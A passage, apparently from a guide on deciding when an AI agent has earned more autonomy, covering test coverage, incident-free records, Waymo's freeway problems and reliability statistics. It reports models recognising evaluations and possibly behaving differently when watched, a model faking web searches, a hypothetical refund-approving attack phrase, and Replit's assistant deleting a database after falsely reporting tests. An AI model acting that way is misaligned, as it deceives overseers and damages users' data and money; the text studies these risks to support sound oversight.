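A test with the wrong mix of tasks therefore gives the wrong failure rate, even if every grade is correct. *Trace2Eval* (2026) compared 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench with real requests to coding agents. All of the benchmark tasks were programming, but only 53.1% of the real requests were. If an agent failed on 10% of programming requests and 30% of everything else, the benchmark would show a 10% failure rate, while the agent's users would see about 19%.

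Benchmark tasks also differ from the requests agents receive in real use. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examined 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with an agent. The engineers' requests were far more varied than the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and often changed purpose during a session. SWE-Bench Pro presents each task in a single message, which almost always asks for a new feature or a bug fix. The paper concludes that no single benchmark can be realistic for everyone.

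The shop can build its own profile from a month of logs, which contain about 600 requests. It would label each one by:

- the reason for the request, such as a damaged item, a late delivery or a double charge
- the tools the agent called
- the state of the account, such as an expired card or a part-payment by gift card

Six reasons, four patterns of tool use and five account states make 120 combinations, with an average of five requests in each, so the shop has to merge combinations that are about equally hard for the agent. It should also use labels it can assign before anyone knows the right answer. Tunctürk's team grouped substances by their number of hazard statements, which is what the agent has to find out. The team notes that a live log would need a substitute, such as the size of the molecule.

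The log will miss some rare, expensive cases, and the finance or fraud team will have to add them. A type of case that never appears in the 600 logged requests could still make up 0.5% of all requests. The shares of types that do appear are also uncertain. If 12 of the 600 customers paid partly by gift card, the true share could be from about 1% to 3.5%.

Musa thought these shares were usually easy to find, because the business side of a company often has the data already. But *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves the problem of deriving profiles from real usage to future work. Musa is probably right about an agent with one job, at least until the mix of requests changes, but for a general assistant it is hard even to list the kinds of request.

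### What the log has to record

A log that records only "success" or "failure" can make an agent look better than the evidence warrants. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this problem for a monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening when the car's plan is safe or by allowing a dangerous plan. In their example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict target and must reach 95% confidence that it meets a somewhat looser one.

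Whether the log records the type of failure matters only once the monitor has failed. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. If the log records the type, the assessor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as a calculation that ignores type would give. If the assessor allows that a good monitor might practically never make one of the two types of error, no number of correct decisions is enough.

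The same thing can happen with refunds. Suppose the shop believes that a good agent sometimes refuses a refund that a customer is owed, but almost never pays one that isn't owed. One wrong payment is then strong evidence that the agent isn't good, while one wrong refusal is not. A log that records both only as "failure" hides the difference. If the type of each failure is already lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two types and using the lowest figure.

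These are worst-case results for invented scenarios, so the exact multiples don't carry over to a shop. But recording the type of failure, the kind of request and the agent's configuration takes little effort, and nobody can reliably reconstruct these details later. Some outcomes also need to be investigated. When a car brakes and no incident follows, someone still has to work out whether it needed to brake. When an agent refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the shop has to check whether it owed the money.

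### The coverage limit

Once the shop has a profile, it can compare it with the evaluation and find the share of live requests, *u*, that are unlike anything it tested. If *e* is the upper bound on the failure rate for the tested kinds, and the agent might fail on every untested request, then the overall failure rate can be as high as

(1 − *u*)*e* + *u*

With *e* at 0.5% and *u* at 2%, the worst case is 2.49%, or about one wrong refund every two days. At $400 each, those mistakes would cost the shop almost $10 per refund, to save $2 on review. More runs on the same tasks barely help:

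| Clean runs on tested kinds | *e* | Worst case if *u* = 2% | Worst case if *u* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 0.5% | 2.49% | 0.70% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.10% | 0.30% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2.00% | 0.20% |

To get the worst case down to 0.5% with 3,000 clean runs, the shop needs *u* to be no more than 0.4%. It could show this by randomly sampling about 750 live requests and finding that they all belong to tested kinds. The bound from the clean runs and the bound on *u* would each have 95% confidence, but the chance that both hold may be only 90%, so a careful team would set each at 97.5%.

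The formula also assumes that the tested kinds of task appear in the same proportions in the evaluation as in production. If they don't, the team needs a separate bound for each kind.

An agent probably won't fail on every new kind of request. One that handles refunds to debit cards will probably manage most refunds to credit cards too. If it fails on a share *v* of untested requests, the last term becomes *uv*, and with 3,000 clean runs and *u* at 2%, the shop can tolerate a *v* of up to 20%. The shop needs evidence that *v* is that low, and the best evidence is a random sample of the unfamiliar requests, with a person checking each result. Fourteen correct results in a row would put *v* below 20% with 95% confidence. At 20 requests a day, 2% of them unfamiliar, the shop would need about five weeks to collect that many.

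The shop can estimate *v* more quickly, but less reliably, by leaving one kind of request out of the agent's development, testing the agent on that kind, and repeating this for the others. If the agent fails on 3% of the requests it wasn't prepared for, 3% is a more sensible guess for *v* than 100%. It may still be too low, since the kinds the team thought of could be easier than the ones it missed. The shop can also reduce *u* by sending unfamiliar requests to a person. If its software recognises nine in ten of them, *u* falls from 2% to 0.2%.

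### Sizewell B

At Sizewell B, tests that didn't represent real demands could not directly support a claim about the protection software's failure rate, and other evidence only partly filled the gap. Littlewood reports that engineers used a tool called MALPAS to analyse the code itself, in the largest exercise of its type ever attempted, but could not analyse some of the more complex parts.

Sizewell B also had a much simpler, hard-wired backup to its 100,000 lines of code. Littlewood explains why such a backup can justify a stronger claim than testing alone. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million, provided that the two are independent. The shop's equivalent would be a rule in its payment software that blocks any refund larger than the original order.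 A person can check a rule like that far more thoroughly than they can check an agent, and the rule also works on kinds of request that were never tested. But it only stops overpayments, and doesn't help a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses.

### Ways to widen coverage

Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail. A team needs both, but removing many faults may prevent few failures. Removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

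| Method | What it adds | What the result can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling real requests | The ordinary mix, including combinations nobody thought of | The live failure rate over the period sampled |
| Extra tasks for rare, costly kinds | Enough cases to judge each kind | The live rate, after reweighting |
| Rewording requests | Sensitivity to phrasing | The live rate, if the wordings are realistic and each request counts once |
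| Injecting faults | Behaviour when tools break | The failure rate when a fault occurs |
| Adversarial tests | Weaknesses an attacker could use | No live rate |
| Turning incidents into tests | A warning if an old failure returns | No live rate |

If 0.1% of requests are of a particular kind, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If the agent always fails on these requests and each failure costs $20,000, the average loss is $20 per refund, ten times what the shop saves on review. The shop therefore has to add such cases deliberately, as Musa's method does for critical operations.

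Adding extra tasks of a rare kind distorts the raw score, but the team can correct this by weighting each kind of task by its share of live requests. Suppose the agent fails on 1 of 200 ordinary tasks and 10 of 100 gift card tasks, and gift cards make up 1% of live requests. The raw failure rate is 3.7%. The reweighted rate is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.6%. This only works if the team knows how common each kind of request is, and the 100 gift card tasks don't reduce the uncertainty about ordinary requests.

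Results from tests with injected faults need a similar correction. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail 20% of the time, so an agent that needed five tool calls would have encountered at least one fault in about two thirds of its runs. If the shop's tools fail on 1% of calls, only about 5% of its refunds will involve a fault. If the agent gets 6% of those refunds wrong, that adds 0.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate, more than half the shop's limit.

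*ReliabilityBench* (2026) estimates what share of bookings would succeed if an agent ran 1,000 times on different wordings of the same request, with occasional tool failures. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) adds variety by steering simulated customers into different conversations. The steering accounts for at most 0.2% of the evaluation's cost when the agent is a leading model. The paper counts the distinct tasks on which the agent fails at least once, which helps find faults but doesn't estimate how often it would fail in production. Simulated customers may also not behave like real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares them with people on 18 selected retail tasks from τ-bench and concludes that they are unreliable substitutes.

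There is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, report that teams rely on their own judgement, using methods such as testing edge cases and clustering similar queries. Only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects concern security, performance, resilience and similar requirements.

### Comparing evaluations with live behaviour

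A team can test how well an evaluation predicts behaviour in live use by recording the prediction before release and checking it afterwards. OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders measured how often each kind occurred in live use.

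OpenAI's predictions from ordinary conversations were much better than those from prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past, which are similar to a team's collection of old incidents. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose live rate changed by at least half, predictions from ordinary conversations got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts, which is little better than chance.

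The predicted rates were less accurate, usually within a factor of two to five of the live rate. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, although they were better for most of the kinds of behaviour whose rates changed substantially. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2.

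Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live software, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. This helps the shop, which can make its test environment match the live one more easily than it can control its customers. But even a twofold error matters near the limit. If the agent gets 0.3% of refunds wrong in a replay of old requests, the live rate could be 0.6%, at which the shop would lose money by removing the reviewer.

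Replaying conversations is harder when the agent changes things as it works. An agent replaying an old refund request must not send the money again, so the test needs an imitation of the payment system. Williams's team used another AI model to imitate the tools in coding sessions. At first, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

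### Agents that recognise a test

An evaluation with the right requests can still mislead if the agent recognises that it is being tested and acts differently. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in every group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of live conversations. It seemed to recognise most of the tests from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. In tests of its alignment, the model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of live conversations. When the researchers replayed real conversations instead, all their measures of test awareness stayed within 2.6 times the live level.

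The ability to tell tests from live use is widespread among models and seems to be growing. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mixture of test and live records. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The models were asked directly, so these figures don't show how often a model thinks about the difference while working.

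If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests as tests, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated without prompting in 11.0% of tests, and Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions being tested in evaluations and in live use, and warns that a low rate doesn't prove the model is unaware.

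There is less evidence about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it treats the situation as unreal.

In the worst case, an agent makes no mistakes in any test it recognises. If it recognises a share *t* of *n* tests, only the other (1 − *t*)*n* runs provide evidence about live use. With 600 clean runs and *t* at 99%, only six runs count, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 39%. The worst case is too pessimistic for most refund errors, because an agent that misunderstands a clause of the policy will probably misunderstand it in a test as well. It is a more serious concern for failures that involve a choice,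 such as skipping an identity check to finish sooner.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A request for a $9,000 refund may look like a test, but if real customers sometimes make such requests, the agent will be equally suspicious of them in live use, so the result still applies. An almost empty customer database raises suspicion only in the test, because the agent will never see one in live use. The shop can avoid most such clues by replaying real requests in a copy of its live system, or by mixing test cases into live traffic as AWS does.

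### Attackers choose their own requests

Everything calculated from an operational profile assumes that requests arrive without regard to the agent's weaknesses, but an attacker looks for them. Suppose one unusual phrase makes the agent approve any refund, and honest customers would use it once in 10 million requests. A random sample of 600 requests will almost certainly miss it. If a fraudster posts the phrase online and ten people use it the next day, their requests make up a third of that day's 30. The shop couldn't have estimated that share from its logs, because nobody had used the phrase before someone discovered that it worked.

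Zhao therefore treats security as a separate argument that a reliability figure can't replace. Adversarial tests can support that argument, but Huo and colleagues note that adversarial inputs are difficult to construct systematically. Passing the tests is also limited evidence of security, because attackers can keep trying. If an agent resists all 200 attacks in a test, attacks of the same kind could still succeed up to 1.5% of the time. At that rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, and a real attacker would also learn from failed attempts.

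The calculation also overestimates how well a simple backup works against attackers, since they will search for a request that gets past both the agent and the rule. Limits that hold even when the agent is completely fooled protect the shop better. If the payment software refunds only the card that paid for the order, and never more than the order cost, a successful attacker can get back only what they spent, though they may also keep the goods.

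## What time in production without an incident shows

In live use, an agent handles real requests through the shop's own systems, in combinations that nobody writing a test would think of. A customer might ask in one message to return a gift, change an address and keep half the order, while the payment provider is responding slowly. Live use also avoids two problems with testing. An agent can recognise a test, and test software can differ from live software. Such software differences caused most of OpenAI's largest prediction errors. According to Littlewood, the only direct ways to measure a program's reliability involve watching it run in its working environment.

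A rule based on time in production might give the refund agent more permissions after 30 days without an incident, meaning a failure that someone noticed and recorded as harmful. This rule is easy to explain and needs no answer key. But 30 days only measures how long the team waited, which can be good evidence about one kind of action and almost none about another.

### From days to exposure

Exposure is the number of times the agent could have failed in a given way. The agent issues 600 refunds in 30 days, so a month with no wrong refunds gives a 95% upper bound of 0.5% on the error rate, under the same conditions as any count of clean runs. Suppose the agent also deletes customer accounts on request, about once a week. Four clean deletions in the same month give an upper bound of 53%. An agent that got half its deletions wrong would still have a 6% chance of getting all four right.

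| Time without a failure | Refunds | Upper bound, refunds | Deletions | Upper bound, deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 280 | 1.1% | 2 | 78% |
| 30 days | 600 | 0.5% | 4 | 53% |
| 8 weeks | 1,120 | 0.27% | 8 | 31% |
| 1 year | 7,300 | 0.04% | 52 | 5.6% |

The shop would have to wait eleven and a half years to lower the bound for deletions to 0.5%. It would do better to have a person keep approving them, which takes one check a week.

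Some work has no natural unit to count, such as watching a server for signs of trouble. The team can then measure exposure in hours or days. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in an exposure of *T* is e^(−*λT*). This falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is

*λ* < 3/*T*

After 30 days without an incident, the true rate could still be one every ten days. At that rate, $400 mistakes would cancel out the $40 a day the shop saves on review. Exposing a customer's bank details costs $50,000, or 1,250 days of those savings. To show that the agent causes such an exposure no more than once every 1,250 days, the shop would need 3,750 days without one, which is more than ten years.

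Exposure adds up across copies of an agent. Ten shops that run the same configuration on similar requests accumulate 600 refunds between them in three days, if they pool their records and define an incident the same way.

### Four kinds of clean record

"No incidents this month" can mean four things:

- no failure: every refund was correct
- no harmful failure: some refunds were wrong, but did no damage worth recording
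- no noticed failure: some did damage, but nobody saw it
- no reported failure: someone saw the damage, but didn't log it

The 0.5% bound assumes that there were no failures at all. An empty incident log usually establishes only that nobody reported one.

Harmless failures matter because the next failure may do harm. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a chemical plant in which a faulty sensor signals a temperature spike that never happened. If the safety system fails to respond, no harm results, but they would still count the failure against the system's reliability, even though an incident log would probably leave it out.

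Customers usually complain when a refund is too small but may say nothing when it is too large, so the errors that cost the shop money are likely to be missing from the log.

People also have reasons not to report what they notice. According to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, partly because drivers want to avoid higher insurance premiums. A team whose agent loses its added permissions after one incident has a similar motive to fix a mistake without reporting it.

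Suppose half of all wrong refunds do damage worth recording, someone notices half of those, and staff log 80% of the ones they notice. Then only one wrong refund in five becomes a recorded incident. A month without incidents gives an upper bound of 2.5% on wrong refunds, five times the shop's limit. The shop would need 150 days without incidents to bring the bound down to 0.5%.

### Harm that appears late

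A failure near the end of the observation period has had little time to be noticed and recorded as an incident. A customer may not discover a missing refund until the next card statement arrives, and an error in the shop's accounts may go unnoticed until someone closes the books for the year.

Suppose wrong refunds take an average of 30 days to surface, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, with many short and a few very long. By the end of a 30-day period, only 37% of the errors made in it would have surfaced. The 600 refunds would then provide about as much evidence as 220 would if errors surfaced immediately, so the upper bound would be 1.4%.

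The shop can lower this bound by waiting before it decides. If it still hears of no errors from the original period, the bound falls to 0.65% after another 30 days and 0.55% after 60. The agent can keep working with its existing permissions in the meantime. The refunds it handles then also count as evidence, though the latest ones again count for less.

The log should record when each failure happened as well as when someone found it. Otherwise a mistake made in March but found later can end a clean record that began in April, or a team can give an agent more permissions in April without knowing that it performed badly in March.

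### Finding failures that nobody reported

A random audit is the most direct way to find errors that are missing from the log. The shop picks finished refunds at random, including ones that nobody complained about, and has someone work out the right answer without seeing the agent's decision. To reach an upper bound of 0.5% on the error rate from audits alone, the shop would need to check 598 refunds and find no errors. At $2 each, this costs $1,196, about as much as a month of review.

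A smaller audit can still give a rough estimate of the share of errors that the log contains. If an audit of 500 refunds finds five wrong ones, and one of those was already in the log, the log seems to contain about a fifth of errors. But with only five errors, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to 72%.

The shop can test its monitoring with seeded cases, which are wrong refunds that staff create on dummy accounts, just as it can test its reviewers with planted errors. If the monitoring catches 18 of 20, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 68% and 99%. The seeded cases can't show how often real customers complain, because no real customer is affected.

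Reversal logs are the easiest of these checks to use, since most systems already keep them. They record when someone undid an action, for example by reissuing a refund or restoring an account, so they can reveal mistakes that staff corrected without filing an incident. Some reversals don't indicate a mistake, such as when a customer changes their mind, so someone has to read a sample. The logs also omit errors that nobody corrected and actions that nobody could undo.

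A team can combine the incident log, the reversal log and a random audit. The reversal log covers every run but includes only mistakes that someone corrected. A random audit can also find uncorrected mistakes, if the auditor recognises them, but it covers few runs. If audits keep finding errors that appear in neither log, the team shouldn't give the agent more permissions just because a month passed without an incident.

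### What calendar time adds

A shop that handled 600 refunds on one busy day would get the same 0.5% bound as a shop that took a month. But that day would probably not include a month-end, an outage at the payment provider or a change in the refund policy. Requests after Christmas may involve more gifts and fewer receipts than requests in June. Some damage also builds up slowly. If an agent approves doubtful claims too easily, word may spread and more people may submit them.

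Some conditions, such as month-ends and outages, occur only occasionally, so the team has to count how often each one occurred during the incident-free period. After one month-end without trouble, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 95% of month-ends go wrong. After twelve, the upper bound falls to 22%. If outages happen every 60 days on average, a 30-day period has a 61% chance of containing none.

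Salako and Muhammad note that self-driving software with too high a failure rate can still go a long time without failing if conditions stay easy.

Waymo's robotaxis have had many problems that depend on the season or on rare events. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, they shut down during a power cut in San Francisco and disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, a problem that driving in dry weather would never have exposed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains that on faster roads the cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

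School buses are another example, since most run only in term time. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they had passed stopped buses with flashing lights. Regulators later opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

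A team can test some of these conditions before they occur in production, for example by switching off the payment system in a test environment or replaying last December's requests in June. This is worth doing for every condition the team can name. Time in production is mainly useful for exposing the agent to conditions the team didn't anticipate.

### How drift makes old evidence stale

Evidence from production also gets weaker with age, because customers, products, policies and connected systems change, and the agent's failure rate can change with them even if nobody modifies the agent. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment.

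Suppose a new product line grows steadily from nothing to 5% of refund requests over a year, and the agent gets 20% of those requests wrong. By the end of the year, the new products add one percentage point to the failure rate, twice the shop's limit. The average for the year would rise by only half a point.

A rough way to allow for drift is to halve the weight of each past refund every 30 days. At 20 refunds a day, the weights never add up to more than about 870 refunds, so the upper bound can't fall below about 0.34%. For weekly account deletions, the total never exceeds about six, so the bound can't fall below about 40%. A half-life of 30 days may be too short for a stable business, but a similar limit applies to any action that is rare relative to how fast conditions change.

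Checking for drift is better than guessing how fast it happens. The shop can compare this month's mix of requests with the mix during the observation period and audit a fresh random sample after any large change. If the mix has barely changed and the audits are clean, the shop has little reason to discard last year's evidence.

### Canary releases

Software teams often use observation periods much shorter than a month. In a canary release, a team sends a small share of live traffic to a new version and the rest to the old one. The team compares the two for anywhere from minutes to days, and goes back to the old version if errors rise.

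This works well for services with a lot of traffic. If a service receives 10 million requests a day, a canary that takes 1% of them for an hour handles about 4,200. If none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.07%. The same method would test the refund agent on very few cases. A new version that handled 10% of refunds for three days would issue six, and six clean refunds give an upper bound of 39%.

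A canary of six refunds can still catch a badly broken version. The chance of at least one error among the six is 98% if the new version gets half its refunds wrong, but only 11% if it gets 2% wrong. The team would also have to notice those errors within three days. A canary is therefore a good way to limit the damage from an update, but it is a poor basis for deciding that an agent no longer needs a reviewer.

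Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), whose work Salako and Muhammad summarise, apply a slower version of the same idea to vehicles. They link each stage of a deployment to a conservative prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead. Early stages expose few people to risk, and safe operation during them supports stronger predictions for later stages.

### Proven in use

At the other extreme, some claims rest on very long service. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, software that was not developed to the standard can qualify through a long operating history. Engineers call such software "proven in use".

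Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case. A client wants to run critical software on an existing operating system and relies on a function that must fail less than once in 10 million hours. The client has detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which that function never failed. By the 3/*T* formula, 30 million hours without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence, and 46 million for 99%, so the client seems to have far more evidence than it needs.

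The logs aren't enough to show that sequences of events in the new installation will follow the same distribution as those already logged. A single run covers everything between start-up and shutdown, and few of the sequences in those runs will ever have occurred twice. Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone could show in practice that the distributions will match.

They conclude that operating history is rarely enough by itself. An assessor usually also needs to know how the software works internally and what its designers meant it to do. For most agents built on a language model, the assessor can inspect the surrounding software and its limits, but can learn far less about how the model works.

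Littlewood mentions a success and a failure of expert judgement about critical systems. The safety records of recent airliners bore out the claims engineers made before the aircraft entered service. But the Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch on its first flight in 1996 because of guidance software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked. The new rocket's faster sideways motion produced a number too large for the software to store.

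When a vendor offers a shop an agent that has issued two million refunds elsewhere without an incident, the shop should ask how those refunds break down by type of request and payment method, and how the other shops found errors.

### Faults that surface once in 5,000 years

Even when conditions stay the same, a long record leaves many faults undiscovered. In 1984, Edward Adams studied IBM problem reports for nine large software products. About a third of the faults would each surface only once in 5,000 years, and the share is between 31% and 34% for every product in the table that Littlewood reproduces. About 1% or fewer of the faults would each surface as often as every 19 months.

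Someone who ran one of these programs for ten years would have a 0.2% chance of encountering any particular fault from the rarest class. Across 5,000 installations, the same fault would occur about once a year. A model provider with many customers can therefore find flaws that a single customer would probably never see, if the customers report them.

For the first product in Adams's table, the rarest third of faults would account for less than 1% of all failures, while the most frequent 2% would account for about two thirds. This explains why software reliability improves quickly at first and then more slowly. In Littlewood's example, a command and control system's average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds as engineers fixed faults, but this less than fourfold improvement took nearly 12 times as much testing.

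As long as use stays the same, the shop can reasonably tolerate faults this rare, unless one of them could cause a disaster. But a fault is rare because the inputs that trigger it are rare, and a new payment method or a new permission can suddenly make those inputs common.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are probably the best-measured example of AI systems that act without supervision, because crashes leave records and the cars log their mileage. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the rate on US roads, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

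Real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes, which makes the task harder. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to judge the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish that their cars were safe by test-driving alone before releasing them to the public.

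Waymo has since driven that kind of distance by carrying passengers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. At the death rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance. Waymo says it still doesn't have enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths.

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of 1,020. They were also in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The injury comparison assumes human drivers fail to report 32% of their injury crashes, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that correction.

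The independent study by IIHS covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish how far their cars had driven, and a count of crashes without mileage can't show how common they are.

IIHS also found that Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's later figures, based on 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two studies measure different things, but the early result may well have been due to chance. A team that divides its agent's record into many small groups should expect some of them to look bad by chance.

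Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, a difference too large to be chance. The figures also combine every software release, because separate figures for each would contain too few crashes to compare. They therefore describe the fleet's history better than they describe the version now on the road.

### The freeway suspensions

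Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where the company has driven much less. It began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Staff expected new kinds of difficulty there. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that one of the company's engineering directors said construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

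NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed by Waymo, records that one of the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and that five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

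The earliest event in the filing came about five months after the public launch. If there were none before it, the cars had a long clean record in construction zones, then failed 13 times on only three days in less than six weeks. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, so neither their failures nor their successes are independent.

Something similar happened after the fix. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that Waymo's later filings list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. If that list is complete, the cars had no incident of this kind for the first 14 weeks after their return. The Cloud Security Alliance's framework requires only eight weeks without a critical incident before an agent can act autonomously.

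A constant rate can't easily explain this pattern. If 11 independent incidents were equally likely to fall on any day between 25 June and 9 November, the chance that all 11 would fall after September would be about one in a million. Part of the explanation is that some incidents weren't independent, since three cars entered the same construction zone on 5 November. The number of freeway rides, the amount of roadwork or the software may also have changed, and the filings may omit earlier incidents.

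On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department called their freeway operations an imminent hazard because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets the same day.

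According to Waymo, none of the 11 incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have affected its injury figures even if those had covered freeways. An average can also hide a problem that does cause injuries. If construction zones made up 0.1% of Waymo's miles, and its cars injured people there ten times as often as human drivers do, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%.

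Crash figures also leave out other failures. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* describes a CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful. At millions of miles a week, both could be true. Judging how serious the problem is would require knowing how often human drivers do the same things on the same streets.

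The suspensions don't undermine the evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people on city streets, but they show that this evidence could not justify freeway driving near construction. California's ban covered only freeways, which is a sensible response when overall performance is good and the weakness is known. Having a reviewer check only gift card refunds is a similar approach.

### A deletion after a short, troubled record

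Waymo's cars may have driven on freeways for months without incident before they failed, but Replit's coding assistant had no comparable record when it deleted a production database in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the software investor using it, was describing the project publicly. The deletion came about nine days in, after he had already complained that the assistant was inventing data and giving false reports about its tests.

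Even eight perfect days would have been weak evidence. If the assistant had one chance a day to delete the database, the upper bound on its daily failure rate would have been 31%. Lemkin's instructions also did not limit the assistant's access to the data. After the incident, Replit said it would separate development databases from live ones so that an assistant working on the code could not damage live data.

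## Whether a record at one permission level supports the next

A team that promotes an agent because of its record relies on an argument like this:

1. The agent was reliable at its present permission level.
2. The people around it will behave as they did before.
3. The next level poses the same tasks.
4. The agent itself will stay the same.
5. So the agent will be reliable at the next level.

Moving the refund agent from its third level to its fourth deliberately removes the person who approves each payment, so the premise that the people around it stay the same is false. The other premises can also be false, but a team can check most of them before the promotion.

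### What a clean record under approval measures

When a person approves every refund, a wrong one goes out only if the agent proposes it and the reviewer misses it, so the incident log measures the agent and its reviewer together. Suppose the reviewers catch 95% of errors. An agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong then makes a wrong payment on 0.5% of them, and it has a 5% chance of completing 600 refunds without one. A clean record over 600 refunds therefore doesn't rule out a 10% error rate. Removing the reviewers would save $40 a day, but that agent would then issue two wrong refunds a day, costing $800.

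The reviewers' corrections would have shown within days how error-prone this agent is. It makes about 60 wrong proposals in 600, and the reviewers would reject or correct about 57 of them. What we can learn from each log depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the agent's own error rate after 600 refunds, assuming someone notices every wrong payment.

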